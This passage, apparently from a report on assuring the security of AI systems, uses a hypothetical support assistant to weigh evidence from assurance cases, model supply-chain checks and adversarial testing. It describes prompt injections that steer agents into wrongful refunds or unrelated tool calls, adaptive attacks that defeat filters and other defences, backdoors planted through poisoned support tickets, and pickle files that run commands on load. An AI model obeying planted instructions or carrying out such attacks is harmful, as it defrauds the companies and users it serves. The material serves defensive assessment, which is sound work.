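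The evidence about the payment software also lasts longer, because it remains valid until someone changes that software, its settings or the accounts that can reach it. Any measurement of how often the model obeys hostile documents is out of date once the company fine-tunes the model again.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) applies this approach to ten kinds of agent, from simple assistants to software engineering agents. Its patterns restrict agents so that they cannot carry out arbitrary tasks. The restrictions have drawbacks. At the support company, for example, an honest customer who is owed €70 must wait for an employee.

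For some designs, a computer can check a proof of the claim. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) contains about 31,600 lines of formal definitions and proofs about defences against injection. One lesson is that a restriction has to take effect by the time the model first reads untrusted text, because an injected instruction can make the model leak data at any moment after that. The method covers only leaks, and only agents that fix their plan before reading such text. It excludes agents whose model chooses each action as it goes along, which may well include the support assistant. The company could not use the proofs for T3 in any case, because a wrongful refund is not a leak.

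The design claim is narrower than the one it replaced, and the payment software could pay an attacker €50 a hundred times without violating it. The company can add a rule that limits automatic refunds to a total of €500 a day, and engineers can test this limit in the same way. An attacker could then use up the daily allowance to make genuine customers wait. That would cost the company less than unlimited refunds, but it belongs in the record of residual risk.

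### Assurance cases

T3 now has several claims that depend on each other, and a matrix has no room to show how. An assurance case does this by setting out each step between the evidence and a top-level claim. The nuclear industry began writing such cases in the 1950s. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (Hawkins, 2025) connects the development of the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the explosion at the Flixborough chemical works in 1974 and the fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform in 1988. In the 1990s, researchers at the University of York and the company Adelard gave the practice a theory, drawing on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's analysis of how people support claims they cannot prove with certainty. In 2021, York researchers published AMLAS, guidance on machine learning in autonomous systems that provides ready-made argument patterns for developers to fill in.

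Two notations are common, Goal Structuring Notation (GSN) and Claims-Arguments-Evidence. According to Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Operationalizing Assurance Cases for Data Scientists*, they differ mainly in what they call their elements. In GSN a claim is a *goal*, the way of breaking it into smaller goals is a *strategy*, and a piece of evidence is a *solution*. *Context* fixes the meaning and scope of a goal, and an *assumption* is something the author takes as true without showing it. GSN is normally a diagram, but an indented list can carry the same argument. For T3:

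- **Goal 1**: A planted document cannot cost the company more than €50 in one refund or €500 in one day.
  - *Context*: the current release of the assistant and of the payment software, identified by their hashes.
  - *Assumption*: the attacker can put documents in the store but cannot log in as an employee or change the payment software.
  - *Strategy*: consider separately the refunds that the software pays automatically and those that an employee approves.
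    - **Goal 2**: The payment software pays no refund above €50 without human approval, whatever the model outputs.
      - *Solution*: record of the code review.
      - *Solution*: log of requests sent directly to the payment software.
    - **Goal 3**: Automatic refunds never exceed €500 a day in total.
      - *Solution*: log of tests at and around the limit, including simultaneous requests.
    - **Goal 4**: Employees reject every request that results from a planted document.
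      - *Solution*: none yet.

Goal 4 was easy to miss while the team was thinking about code. Like the earlier claim about the model, it covers all inputs, but it relies on a tired employee instead. The company could test its staff with fake requests, but the tests could not show that the goal holds for every request. A better option may be to change the top goal. Suppose the software refuses any refund above €200, even with approval, and caps approved refunds at €1,000 a day. The company can then drop Goal 4 and claim that a planted document cannot cost it more than €200 in one refund or €1,500 in one day. This claim sounds weaker than Goal 1, but the company has evidence for all of it.

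Hawkins summarises a six-step method by Tim Kelly of York for building such arguments. The writer of the argument states a claim, defines its terms, chooses a strategy, states its basis, and breaks the claim into smaller ones. These steps repeat until evidence can support each claim directly, and the sixth step is to cite that evidence. In Hawkins's example, the claim is that an insulin pump is "adequately safe for routine use", and the writer must say which pump, what counts as routine, and how safe is adequate. Defining the terms of Goal 1 in the same way would raise the question of whether "planted" includes a genuine document that a supplier's hacked computer has altered.

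Hawkins also advises authors to separate the *risk argument*, which concerns the causes of harm, from the *confidence argument*, which gives reasons to trust the risk argument. The rule in the payment software belongs to the risk argument, and the tester's qualifications belong to the confidence argument. When authors mix the two, readers struggle to find what stops the attack.

### Defeaters and deficits

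A *defeater* is a reason to doubt an argument. Hawkins distinguishes two kinds. A *rebutting* challenge is evidence that the claim is false, such as an entry in the accounts for an €80 refund that nobody approved. An *undercutting* challenge is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even though the claim may be true. Suppose the tests ran on a practice server where the approval rule was switched on, but the live server has its own settings. The live server may still enforce the rule, but the test log is no longer evidence that it does.

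An *assurance deficit* is a gap in what the team knows. For example, nobody may have checked whether the finance department has another tool that the assistant could use to pay refunds in bulk. *E-LENS* (Zhou and Chen, 2025) calls deficits and logical fallacies "assurance weakeners", which can undermine users' confidence in an argument. A team can close a deficit by finding the missing information, narrow the claim so that the gap no longer matters, or leave the gap open and list it as a residual risk for the manager to accept. If the team leaves the bulk tool out of the argument because nobody is sure about it, the manager accepts that risk unknowingly.

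### Three ways to map threats to evidence

Several authors have proposed general schemes for organising this work, and three of them show how differently people understand the task.

Kapusta and colleagues organise assurance around claims. Their top-level claim is that the system, within its defined scope, will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks throughout its life. Developers break this claim down, build an assurance case for it, and go through repeated rounds of assessment and improvement. Review and acceptance are separate steps, and developers must reassess the system at regular intervals and after major changes. One aim is to stop different specialists from each clearing a system in isolation. For example, a safety board may confirm that a robot's machinery is reliable without knowing that a manipulated image can make the robot move dangerously.

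The scheme would make clear to the support company when someone must accept the T3 argument and when that acceptance must be reviewed. It would not help the company decide whether €50 is a sensible limit or how to test it. Kapusta and colleagues deliberately prescribe no acceptance criteria and leave many methods to the developer. This makes the scheme adaptable, but two teams could follow it faithfully and still hold similar systems to very different standards.

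*AI Security Assurance* (Shukla, Wen and Katt, 2025) describes a method for rating a system's overall security. The evaluation team writes a profile of the system that includes its security and ethical requirements, decides which parts to evaluate, and applies methods such as threat modelling, security tests and audits. It then combines the results into an assurance level, from basic to high. "High" means strong controls and low residual risk, while "basic" means significant risks remain unaddressed.

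A single level is convenient for a board or a customer, but it hides the differences in the matrix. The assistant has strong evidence for T3 and weak evidence for T2, and an attacker needs to exploit only one of the two. The word "basic" could also mislead a hurried reader into thinking that the system has passed a basic check. Shukla and colleagues acknowledge that the framework is conceptual and that its usefulness in practice still needs validation.

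Burton is the most specific about the evidence itself. He distinguishes four categories, and T3 can illustrate them with made-up numbers:

- *Direct measurement of the failure rate.* Testers plant 1,000 hostile documents, and the model requests a wrongful refund in response to 30 of them, a rate of 3%.
- *Study of the model's weaknesses.* The testers find that 25 of the 30 documents imitated the layout of a company policy.
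- *Measures during operation.* A check on outgoing requests blocks 27 of the 30, which leaves a failure rate of 0.3%.
- *Measures during design.* The team keeps customers' attachments out of the store and repeats the tests.

The categories support each other. Engineers who know that fake policies cause most of the failures know what the check should look for, and they can use the share of errors it catches to work out how good the model itself has to be. Burton's acceptance criterion is a minimum probability that the system meets its guarantee, so a team that requires 99.5% would accept the assistant only with the check.

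However, Burton was writing about safety, and his main example is a car that must recognise pedestrians. The failure rate depends on how often each kind of input occurs, which he concedes nobody can characterise perfectly even for a road. An attacker who discovers one of the three documents that got through will send more like it, and the rate could climb from 0.3% to nearly 100% within a day. A limit in the payment software still works even if every document is hostile. Burton's categories remain useful for sorting evidence about T3, but the percentage cannot be used to forecast losses.

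### Paper safety

The documents this process produces can reassure people who ought to be worried. On 2 September 2006, an RAF Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after leaking fuel met a hot pipe, and all 14 people on board died. The aircraft had a safety case, which the official inquiry, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), heavily criticised. *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017), a speech by the inquiry's author, recounts how the safety case was produced. The manufacturers took four years and charged several hundred thousand pounds. Nobody who flew or maintained the aircraft at its base took part, and few there knew the document existed. Officials signed it off during a PowerPoint session, when 40% of the risks, including the one that destroyed the aircraft, were still open or poorly mitigated.

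Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety". He found that military safety cases in general were too long, that consultants with little practical knowledge of the equipment often wrote them, and that auditors tended to check the process rather than the substance. He was also wary of GSN, having seen diagrams yards long, and warned that complexity can give false comfort. The support company could easily repeat these mistakes. For example, a consultant hired to write the T3 argument might never learn that support staff upload customers' attachments to the document store every Friday.

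The safety engineer Nancy Leveson, a critic of safety cases since at least *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011), has a more fundamental objection. She argues that they encourage confirmation bias, because an author who sets out to show that a system is safe will probably find support for that conclusion and overlook evidence against it. In *NYTimes* (2014), a mailing-list discussion named after a newspaper article, she contrasted this with a process that regulators prescribe, in which the manufacturer does not choose what information the regulator sees. The objection is stronger in security, because attackers deliberately search for whatever the author overlooked.

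Peter Ladkin, a computer scientist, replied in the same discussion by asking why the engineers who certify civil aircraft do not suffer badly from the same bias. A prescribed process also needs a basis in experience. For aircraft parts, it can draw on decades of accidents, but nobody has comparable experience of poisoned support tickets, so a regulator who prescribed a test for them today might well choose the wrong one.

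Wilkinson, who used to regulate North Sea oil platforms, offers a different answer in *Wilkinson Review of Leveson Paper*. He accepts that confirmation bias is a problem and says that this is why the British and Australian offshore regimes place so much emphasis on a regulator who challenges each case rigorously. He also disputes Leveson's statement that industries with safety cases, such as offshore oil, have had much higher accident rates, because she gives no source for it. Most companies that deploy a chatbot have no regulator to challenge their case this way, and would have to find someone else to do it.

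Haddon-Cave criticized safety cases but wanted to keep them. He recommended that the armed forces write them in-house, keep them short, involve the people who operate the equipment, and call them "risk cases" to discourage the assumption that the system is safe. Hawkins would have the writer look for rebutting and undercutting challenges after breaking down a claim, before going any further. In the T3 argument, someone would have to challenge the €50 rule before anybody spent time on the test log.

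These remedies are sensible, but there is little evidence on how well they work, or on whether assurance cases work at all. In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, who all work at York, where much of the method originated, found almost no rigorous research on whether the cases improve safety more than other uses of the same money. Wilkinson cites a 2003 study by the consultancy Vectra Group, which found good support for the view that the offshore rules helped companies identify hazards, and that some companies were thinking about their operations in a structured way for the first time. But the study was a literature review of perceived benefits, and serious accidents are so rare that it is hard to show whether a safety case prevented any.

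The research on security is thinner still. Mohamad and colleagues searched three databases and found 51 relevant studies of security assurance cases. The studies described many ways to create a case, but none that adequately met the constraints of industry. The people who invented an approach usually validated it themselves. Few studies dealt with checking the quality of a case or keeping it up to date. A security expert at Volvo Trucks judged that CASCADE, Mohamad's own method, suited the way the company works, but this does not show that the method made the trucks harder to attack.

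Mohamad's work with companies also suggests why security assurance cases can become paper exercises. Staff at a large vehicle manufacturer proposed uses for these cases, and its security experts ranked them. The top five included assessing a product's security, deciding whether it was ready to ship, proving compliance to the authorities, and defending the company in court. An author who expects to show the document to a judge has little incentive to record an unresolved defeater. Separate discussions with six companies showed that individual teams mostly handled security evidence themselves, without a company-wide system, and that the obstacles were more organisational than technical.

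*LLMs as Judges* (2025) describes assurance case review as still mostly manual and proposes having a language model apply formal review criteria, with a person supervising. This could catch a goal with no solution beneath it, like Goal 4, but is less likely to reveal the Friday uploads if nobody has written them down. To uncover those, the support company could give a draft of the argument to the employees who run the document store and ask them to find a way to get an €80 refund past it.

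## What can supply-chain security prove?

For T1, a tampered model file, the support company already requires evidence that the hash of every file it loads matches a list the developer signed. Supply-chain security provides the tools for this. It probably offers the firmest evidence of the three fields, because a computer can do most of the checking without human judgement. But each check establishes something quite narrow, and people easily read too much into a successful one.

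### Hashes, signatures and attestations

SHA-256 is a common way of computing a file's *hash*. Changing a single weight produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct two files with the same hash. If the company hashes its download and gets the expected hash, it has the expected file. But if it copied the expected hash from the download page, an attacker who replaced the file could have replaced the hash as well.

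A *digital signature* deals with this. The developer signs the hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. The developer then has to manage the secret key for years. *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (Schorlemmer, Kalu and colleagues, 2024) lists several ways this goes wrong, including expired keys and public keys that users cannot find. Sigstore, a set of free signing tools, avoids long-lived keys. It ties each signature to the signer's online identity and records it in a public log that anyone can audit (Google, 2025).

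According to Sigstore's *Security model*, users can then verify that distributors "are who they say they are". The company still has to know which distributor to expect. Mithril Security uploaded its altered model in 2023 under the name "EleuterAI", one letter short of the real developer, EleutherAI, and a signature from that account would have been valid.

An *attestation* is a signed statement about how somebody made a file. In-toto, a framework for such statements, pairs the hash of an artefact with a description of the step that produced it. For the assistant, an attestation might record that a training job read the base model with hash A and the tickets with hash B, then wrote the weights with hash C. For software builds, SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard such a description is to forge. At the first build level, the description only has to exist. At the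 second, a hosted build service must generate and sign it. At the third, the service must also keep the signing keys out of reach of the people who define the build.

A model is usually a folder of files. If the developer signed each file separately, an attacker could combine genuine weights with a genuine but older tokenizer. The Open Source Security Foundation's model signing specification (OpenSSF, 2025) covers the whole folder with one signature. The signer creates and signs a manifest, which Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes as a list of every file's path and hash. NVIDIA signs all the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025), a library for signing and checking models, was still labelled "alpha".

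| Check | What a pass shows | How T1 could still succeed |
|---|---|---|
| Hash | The file is identical to one that somebody hashed earlier | The attacker supplied both the file and the hash |
| Signature | Someone with this key or account approved this hash | The attacker stole the key, or the company accepted the wrong signer |
| Attestation | A named service states that it made this file from these inputs | The attacker controls the service |
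| Signed manifest | The folder contains exactly the files that the signer approved together | Someone altered a file before the developer signed |

### The signed file may not be the one that runs

Many people who download an open model run a *quantized* copy of the developer's weights, rounded to fewer bits so that the model fits on cheaper hardware. Often a third party makes the copy. The developer's signature does not match it, even if the third party was honest, because the files have changed.

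The third party could sign the copy, but Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that a dishonest one could just as easily sign a backdoored copy. The signature would show who published the copy, but not that it was faithfully converted from the original. To establish that, somebody has to repeat the conversion and compare the results bit for bit. This works well for ordinary software. Over 96% of the packages in a recent release of Debian, a version of Linux, came out identical in repeated builds.

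In August 2026, Liu and Tsai examined the 200 most-downloaded Hugging Face repositories of models in GGUF, a popular format for quantized models. Two contained no model weights. None of the other 198 recorded the conversion software's build environment, such as the compiler settings and processor type, and the file format has no field for these details. Only 19 of the model cards gave the software's version.

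On some machines, the compiler merges a multiplication and an addition into one operation, which rounds slightly differently and can change the stored weights. Using only the published instructions, Liu and Tsai reproduced one of eight files from four repositories. After they supplied the right compiler setting and the exact precision used for each part of the model, seven of the eight matched on one common type of processor. Turning off the merged operation made no measurable difference to the one model whose quality they tested. The missing information is therefore small and easy to publish, at least for recent versions of the software.

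The support company can avoid most of this problem by downloading the signed originals and doing any conversion itself. It would then also need to hash the converted file, because a log that covers only the download would not describe the model that answers customers.

### Why loading a model can run a program

A pickle file is a list of instructions for rebuilding objects in the Python programming language, and loading the file runs them. *DITTO* (Qin, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can exploit this. Most instructions are routine, such as adding a value to a list. But a model may contain unusual objects, so pickle also has an instruction that fetches a function by name from the software on the computer, and another that calls the function with whatever values the file supplies. Developers use these two instructions to rebuild a layer of the network, but an attacker can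 use them to fetch the function that runs operating system commands and give it a command. The command runs while the model is loading, before anyone has asked the model a question.

A safetensors file has a header followed by numbers. The header gives the name, number type, shape and position of each block of weights, and the loading program copies the numbers into memory. The format has no way to express an instruction such as "call this function", so an attacker would need to find a bug in the loading program, which is much harder. Safetensors therefore supports the claim that loading the weights runs no code stored with them. This claim does not cover the other files in the folder, and *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution* (2026) notes that some models need custom code to work.

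Pickle remains common. Qin and colleagues found pickle-based files in 929 (9.3%) of 10,023 Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 with more than 1,000 downloads a month. These included models from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM. *An Empirical Study of Safetensors' Usage Trends and Developers' Perceptions* (2025) lists joblib, dill and several other formats with the same weakness, so banning files ending in ".pkl" would not be enough.

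PyTorch, a widely used framework for building models, has a restricted mode that loads pickle files but permits only a short list of functions. In a test reported in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* (2026), this mode blocked every malicious file, but also 96 of 254 harmless ones. Users who need one of the blocked models may turn the protection off. The support company can easily refuse everything except safetensors files, because many open-weight language models are available in that format.

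### What scanners find and miss

Public collections also rely on scanners. Most search a file for suspicious instructions without loading it. Others load the model on an isolated machine and watch what it does.

Two studies from 2026 used the second method to estimate how common malicious models are. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution* covered Hugging Face repositories last updated in 2025. Its system loaded 77,974 model files and flagged 23, all of which manual inspection confirmed were malicious. Ali and Case (2026), in *I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do*, scanned 145,000 models uploaded to three platforms over about six weeks that spring. They found 41 malicious models, all among the 105,000 from Hugging Face. The rates were roughly one in 3,400 files in the first study and one in 2,600 Hugging Face models in the second.

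These rates are low, but one bad file can be enough to compromise a computer. Ali and Case found a repository labeled as a version of Qwen2, a well-known language model. It should have contained about 300 megabytes of weights, but the file was only 10 kilobytes, and it gave a stranger remote control of any computer that loaded it. The repository had 108 downloads over three days, and none of the platform's scanners flagged it.

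Ali and Case also ran four scanners of the first kind on their 41 malicious models, and on an older collection that researchers often use for testing:

| Scanner | Caught, of 84 malicious files in the older collection | False alarms, of 252 harmless files | Caught, of the 41 malicious models from 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 75 | 16 | 12 |
| PickleScan | 79 | 16 | 23 |
| ModelAudit | 82 | 91 | 38 |
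| Fickling | 2 | 252 | 33 |

ModelScan caught 89% of the older files but only 29% of the new ones. A likely reason is that the older attacks are well known and scanner developers have had time to write rules for them. *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, which used much the same older collection, reports that ModelScan missed only 5 of 59 malicious files, or 8.5%. A company that relied on this figure would underestimate how many malicious files ModelScan would miss among new uploads.

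The last column covers only the 41 malicious models that Ali and Case's tool found, so the comparison leaves out any that the tool missed. To check for these, they ran the four scanners on 10,000 of the models in the study and inspected all 565 that at least one scanner flagged. Eight were malicious, and their own tool had caught five of those, so the true total is probably above 41. The other 557 were false alarms. At that rate, a company would have to inspect about 70 flagged models for each malicious one, which few small companies would keep doing for long.

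Results also depend on the scanner's setup and on what counts as malicious. In Ali and Case's tests, Fickling caught 2 of the 84 older files, but it missed none in *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, which used a different version and a mode that checks files as they load. That paper also reclassified 21 "malicious" files as harmless, since most only printed a message. A scan report is hard to interpret unless it gives the scanner's version, settings and the behaviour it checked for. Even then, "nothing found" is weak evidence for T1, and the company gains more from a matching signature and a format that cannot run code.

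No scanner of this kind would have caught Mithril's altered model either. Its false information was in the weights, and they loaded normally.

### Bills of materials

An SBOM is a bill of materials for ordinary software. Its main use is tracing a flawed component to the systems that contain it, which works best if every supplier records the same details.

*2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)* (2026), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and agencies from more than a dozen other countries, replaces a 2021 list. New elements include each component's hash and licence and the SBOM author's signature. The guidance also applies to AI systems, but leaves any extra elements for them to other documents.

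The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published such a document in May, under the leadership of Germany's BSI and Italy's ACN. It arranges the elements of an AI bill of materials (AIBOM) in seven groups: the bill itself, the whole system, models, datasets, infrastructure, security measures, and performance indicators. The list is voluntary. For the support assistant, a few of the entries might look like this:

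| Element | Entry for the assistant | How someone else could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Model hash | Hash of the tuned weights | Hash the file in use |
| Model lineage | Fine-tuned from a named base model | Rely on an attestation, or repeat the fine-tuning |
| Dataset hash | Hash of the ticket archive | Hash the archive, if the company grants access |
| Dataset provenance | Support tickets from customers, 2021 to 2025 | Compare a sample with account records |
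| Security controls | Filter against prompt injection | Test the filter, since the entry shows only that the company listed one |

Under the G7 document, whoever writes a bill without access to the model file enters the hash as "unknown". A company that used a closed model through a programming interface would lack this access, so it could not perform the T1 check. The working group cautions that an AIBOM is not sufficient for security. Organisations have to connect it to other tools, such as those that track vulnerabilities.

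The two dominant formats are SPDX and CycloneDX. SPDX added profiles for AI and datasets in version 3.0, which its working group released on 16 April 2024, according to *Building an Open AIBOM Standard in the Wild* (2025). The AI profile's fields include a model's type, training, limitations and performance measures. The dataset profile covers how the data was collected and prepared, its known biases and whether it contains sensitive personal information. SPDX can also record that a particular model was trained or tested on a particular dataset. CycloneDX treats models and datasets as types of component, and since version 1.5 it has supported model cards that cover the architecture, training data and test results.

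*TAIBOM* (2025), a proposal for a stricter format, argues that neither SPDX nor CycloneDX describes datasets adequately. CycloneDX is indeed poor at relating one dataset to another, such as two parts of a larger collection, but the claim that SPDX treats data as generic files is hard to reconcile with its dataset profile. Security evidence is a clearer gap, since Nathanson and colleagues found no dedicated fields in either format for whether a model file loads safely. *AIGen* (Pepe, D'Amici and Bifolco, 2026) also reports that few tools can generate SPDX 3.0 bills of materials for AI.

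The European Union's Cyber Resilience Act will make ordinary SBOMs compulsory for many suppliers. CISA's guidance notes that manufacturers of "products with digital elements" must include one in their technical documentation. Under the timetable the EU adopted in 2024, manufacturers had to start reporting actively exploited vulnerabilities on 11 September 2026, and the main requirements, including the SBOM, apply from 11 December 2027. The SBOM must cover at least a product's top-level dependencies, and this wording does not require a list of training data. The support company runs its assistant but does not sell it, so the duty would more likely fall on the company's software suppliers.

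### How many models come with these records?

Few models seem to come with complete records, though the evidence on signing is old. Schorlemmer and colleagues studied four public collections and found that only 20.2% of the signatures on Hugging Face were sound. Those signatures covered individual changes to a repository instead of the finished model, and developers could mix signed and unsigned changes. The study predates the OpenSSF specification, and no comparable count seems to have appeared since.

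Perhaps the most useful finding is that nearly everything on Maven, a collection of Java software that requires signatures, was signed, while news of major attacks had no visible effect on how often developers signed. If the same holds for AI models, a signing requirement from Hugging Face would increase signing more than another warning would.

Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, provide newer figures on provenance and licences. They started with about 152,000 Hugging Face models, which were those with at least one "like" and the models they derived from. They could link only 39,942 (26%) to a named training dataset, even counting datasets listed by an ancestor model. A named dataset is also far from a complete account of what went into a model.

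For licences, they checked 4,077 models that were labelled with one of three permissive licences and that other people had built into applications. These licences allow almost any use, provided that the licence text and copyright notice stay with the work. The licence text was included with 4.2% of the models, and both the text and the notice with 3.2%. Among the applications, which were on GitHub, 74.2% had both. A program that fills in an AIBOM by copying labels from Hugging Face would therefore record "Apache 2.0" for thousands of models whose publishers never supplied the licence. A missing licence file does not make a model easier to attack.

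### When every check passes and the model is still poisoned

As T2 shows, Google's explanation of model signing goes too far in claiming that signing "guarantees that each model user can trust the model" if nobody has compromised the training infrastructure. Suppose an attacker opens an ordinary customer account and sends the support company 200 complaints, each containing the same odd phrase and worded so that staff will reply with a refund. The company then does everything properly. It hashes the ticket archive, fine-tunes on a secure server that produces an attestation, stores the weights as safetensors, signs the folder and lists it all in an AIBOM.

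Every check passes, and the records are accurate. The archive has not changed since the company hashed it, the server used that archive, and the weights are exactly those that came out of training. The weights may still contain a backdoor, because integrity checks compare a file with an earlier version of itself, and in this case there was never a clean version.

Some researchers reply that the records should start earlier, with the training data. *TAIBOM* proposes a signed record of each dataset's hash, source, licence and time of access, linked to the training settings and the finished model. An individual draft that Sharif submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, an internet standards body, goes further and describes an unbroken cryptographic chain from the training data to each answer a model gives.

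This would help with T2 by blocking attacks that add tickets directly to the archive after the company has signed it. It would also make recovery easier. If the company later found the odd phrase in 200 tickets from one account, it could identify every model that was trained on them and retrain those models without anything that account sent. But the chain would not have stopped the attack, because each ticket would be correctly recorded as written by a customer.

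The computing is the cheap part of such a chain. *Sentry* (2025), a system for authenticating models and datasets, concentrates on hashing because the files are so large, but a single processor core can hash roughly a gigabyte a second. At that speed a year's tickets would take a few seconds, and a 50-terabyte collection of web text about 14 hours. The larger costs lie elsewhere:

- *Old data.* The company has to record who submitted each ticket when it arrives. For tickets from 2021, that information may no longer exist.
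- *Deletion.* A customer may ask the company to erase personal data. Once it deletes a ticket, the hash of the whole archive no longer matches, so it needs a hash for every ticket and a record of each removal.
- *Secrecy.* Developers often keep their training data confidential. They could publish a signed hash of it, but outsiders cannot look for poison in a hash.
- *Verification.* To confirm that a model really came from the stated data, someone would have to repeat the training. For a leading model hardly anyone could afford this, and the result might not match anyway. Liu and Tsai had trouble reproducing even a conversion that only rounds the weights.

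The support company could reasonably pay for the first two, since its archive is small and it controls how tickets arrive. It can do little about the base model's training data except record the assumption that the data is clean. Someone would have to test the assistant to learn whether any of the tickets changed its behavior.

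## What can adversarial testing prove?

In adversarial testing, people or programs attack a system and record what happens. One successful attack proves that the tested version is vulnerable. A run of failed attacks is harder to interpret, because its significance depends on how many attacks the testers tried, how they chose them, and whether a real attacker would choose the same way.

Testers have five main methods:

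| Test | What the tester does | What it measures | Artefact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teaming | Looks for attacks by hand and changes approach along the way | Whether skilled people can break the system in the time allowed | A log of attempts and a report on those that worked |
| Automated attack suite | Runs a program that replays stored attacks or generates new ones | The attack success rate, or share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal | A results file with a rate for each attack |
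| Backdoor scan | Searches the model's weights or behaviour for signs of a hidden trigger | Whether the model resembles known backdoored models | A scan report, sometimes with suspected triggers |
| Extraction and membership-inference tests | Tries to draw out training text, or to tell whether a given record was in the training data | How much the model reveals about its training data | A list of recovered text, or a table of error rates |
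| Certified robustness | Calculates how far an input can change before the output might | The distance within which no attack can succeed | A certificate that states the distance and the assumptions |

Success is easy to judge for T3, because the company either pays a refund or doesn't. When success depends on what a model wrote, testers often have another language model grade it. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Attacker Moves Second* that attacks can fool these graders too, and they checked their own successful attacks by hand. The log should also state what the attackers knew and how many attempts they made, because ten successes in twelve attempts is a very different result from ten in 100,000.

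### What a run of failures shows

Suppose a tester puts 300 hostile documents into the assistant's store, one at a time, and none triggers a refund. If each document has the same chance *p* of working, the chance of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance drops to 5%:

(1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup> = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For 300 clean trials the bound is 1%, because if the true rate were higher, the tester would have had less than a 5% chance of seeing no refunds.

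Attackers rarely stop after one try, so even a 1% success rate per attempt matters. If each of 100 independent attempts has a 1% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or 63%. To be 95% confident that an attacker making 100 attempts has no more than a 5% chance of succeeding, the tester would have to show that the success rate per attempt is at most about 0.05%, which takes roughly 5,800 trials with no successful attack.

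The calculation also assumes the trials are independent. If the tester wrote ten documents and reworded each one 30 times, and the rewording makes no difference to the model, there were effectively only ten trials. The upper bound is then 26%.

An attacker's attempts may not be independent either. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, describes tests on an agent in simulated workplaces. Attacks aimed at five malicious tasks, from sending a harmless email to stealing files, succeeded 57% of the time on average. When the testers tried each attack 25 times, an average of 80% worked at least once. If every attempt had an independent 57% chance, practically all the attacks would have worked within 25 tries, so some cases must have been much harder than others. Success rates also differed widely between tasks, so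 the support company has good reason to report refunds separately instead of averaging them with milder misbehaviour.

### Attackers who adapt

A more serious problem, which also affects Burton's failure rates, is that the bound applies to the average over documents like those in the test, but an attacker does not choose documents at random. Suppose one document in 10,000 works every time. A tester who draws 300 at random has a 97% chance of missing it, and the 1% bound will still be correct for that population. An attacker who finds the document can reuse it and succeed on every attempt.

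In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026) built 100 scenarios in which an agent working on a user's task receives a tool result containing planted text. The attack succeeds if the agent then makes a specific tool call, unrelated to the task, with the right details. The attacker was a team of 16 AI agents that shared notes and could query the target up to 320 times per scenario. When any of three weaker Gemini models ran the attack, Google's Gemini 4 Argon resisted in all 100 scenarios for 150 queries, which gives an upper bound of 3% on the attack's success rate. But when Argon ran the attack against the same target, it succeeded in 13 scenarios within 150 queries and in 34 within 320.

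These percentages do not predict refund fraud. The researchers had switched off the Gemini models' external defences, and the planted tasks were harmless, so the models might have been less likely to refuse them than a request for money. But the same attacker succeeded in 99 of 100 scenarios against each of three open-weight models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The support company built its assistant on an open-weight model, so it should probably assume that a determined attacker can steer the assistant.

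Published defences have fared badly against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed with knowledge of the defence they face. Nasr and colleagues took 12 defences, most of which had originally reported success rates near zero, and attacked each with whichever method seemed most promising. The methods included trial-and-error learning, automated search and a contest with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences failed over 90% of the time:

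- *Extra instructions.* Two defences use prompts to keep the model focused on the user's request. Fixed attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time, and adaptive ones over 95%.
- *Training on known attacks.* For a model called MetaSecAlign, the rate rose from 2% to 96%.
- *Filters.* Adaptive attacks got past three of four filters more than 90% of the time, and past PIGuard, the most resistant, 71% of the time. Many of the successful texts did not look hostile.
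- *Hidden checks.* MELON runs the agent a second time on a different task and compares its actions. Attacks succeeded 76% of the time without knowledge of this design, and 95% with it.

The results can't be used to rank the defences, because the researchers generally followed the test originally used for each one. They also gave their attackers ample computing power and, for the filters, access to the filter's confidence score, which a real company would keep from its customers. These conditions are reasonable for finding out whether a defence works at all, but they overstate what a casual fraudster could do. An evaluation can never prove that a defence is robust, and at best can show that testers tried hard to break it and failed.

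CAISI had seen the same pattern in the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet released in October 2024. The strongest known attack hijacked the agent 11% of the time. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the tasks and tested them on others they had held back, where the best one worked 81% of the time. The upgraded model resisted the old attacks much better than its predecessor did, so the result doesn't suggest carelessness by its developer. The old attacks had become a poor guide to what a new attacker could do.

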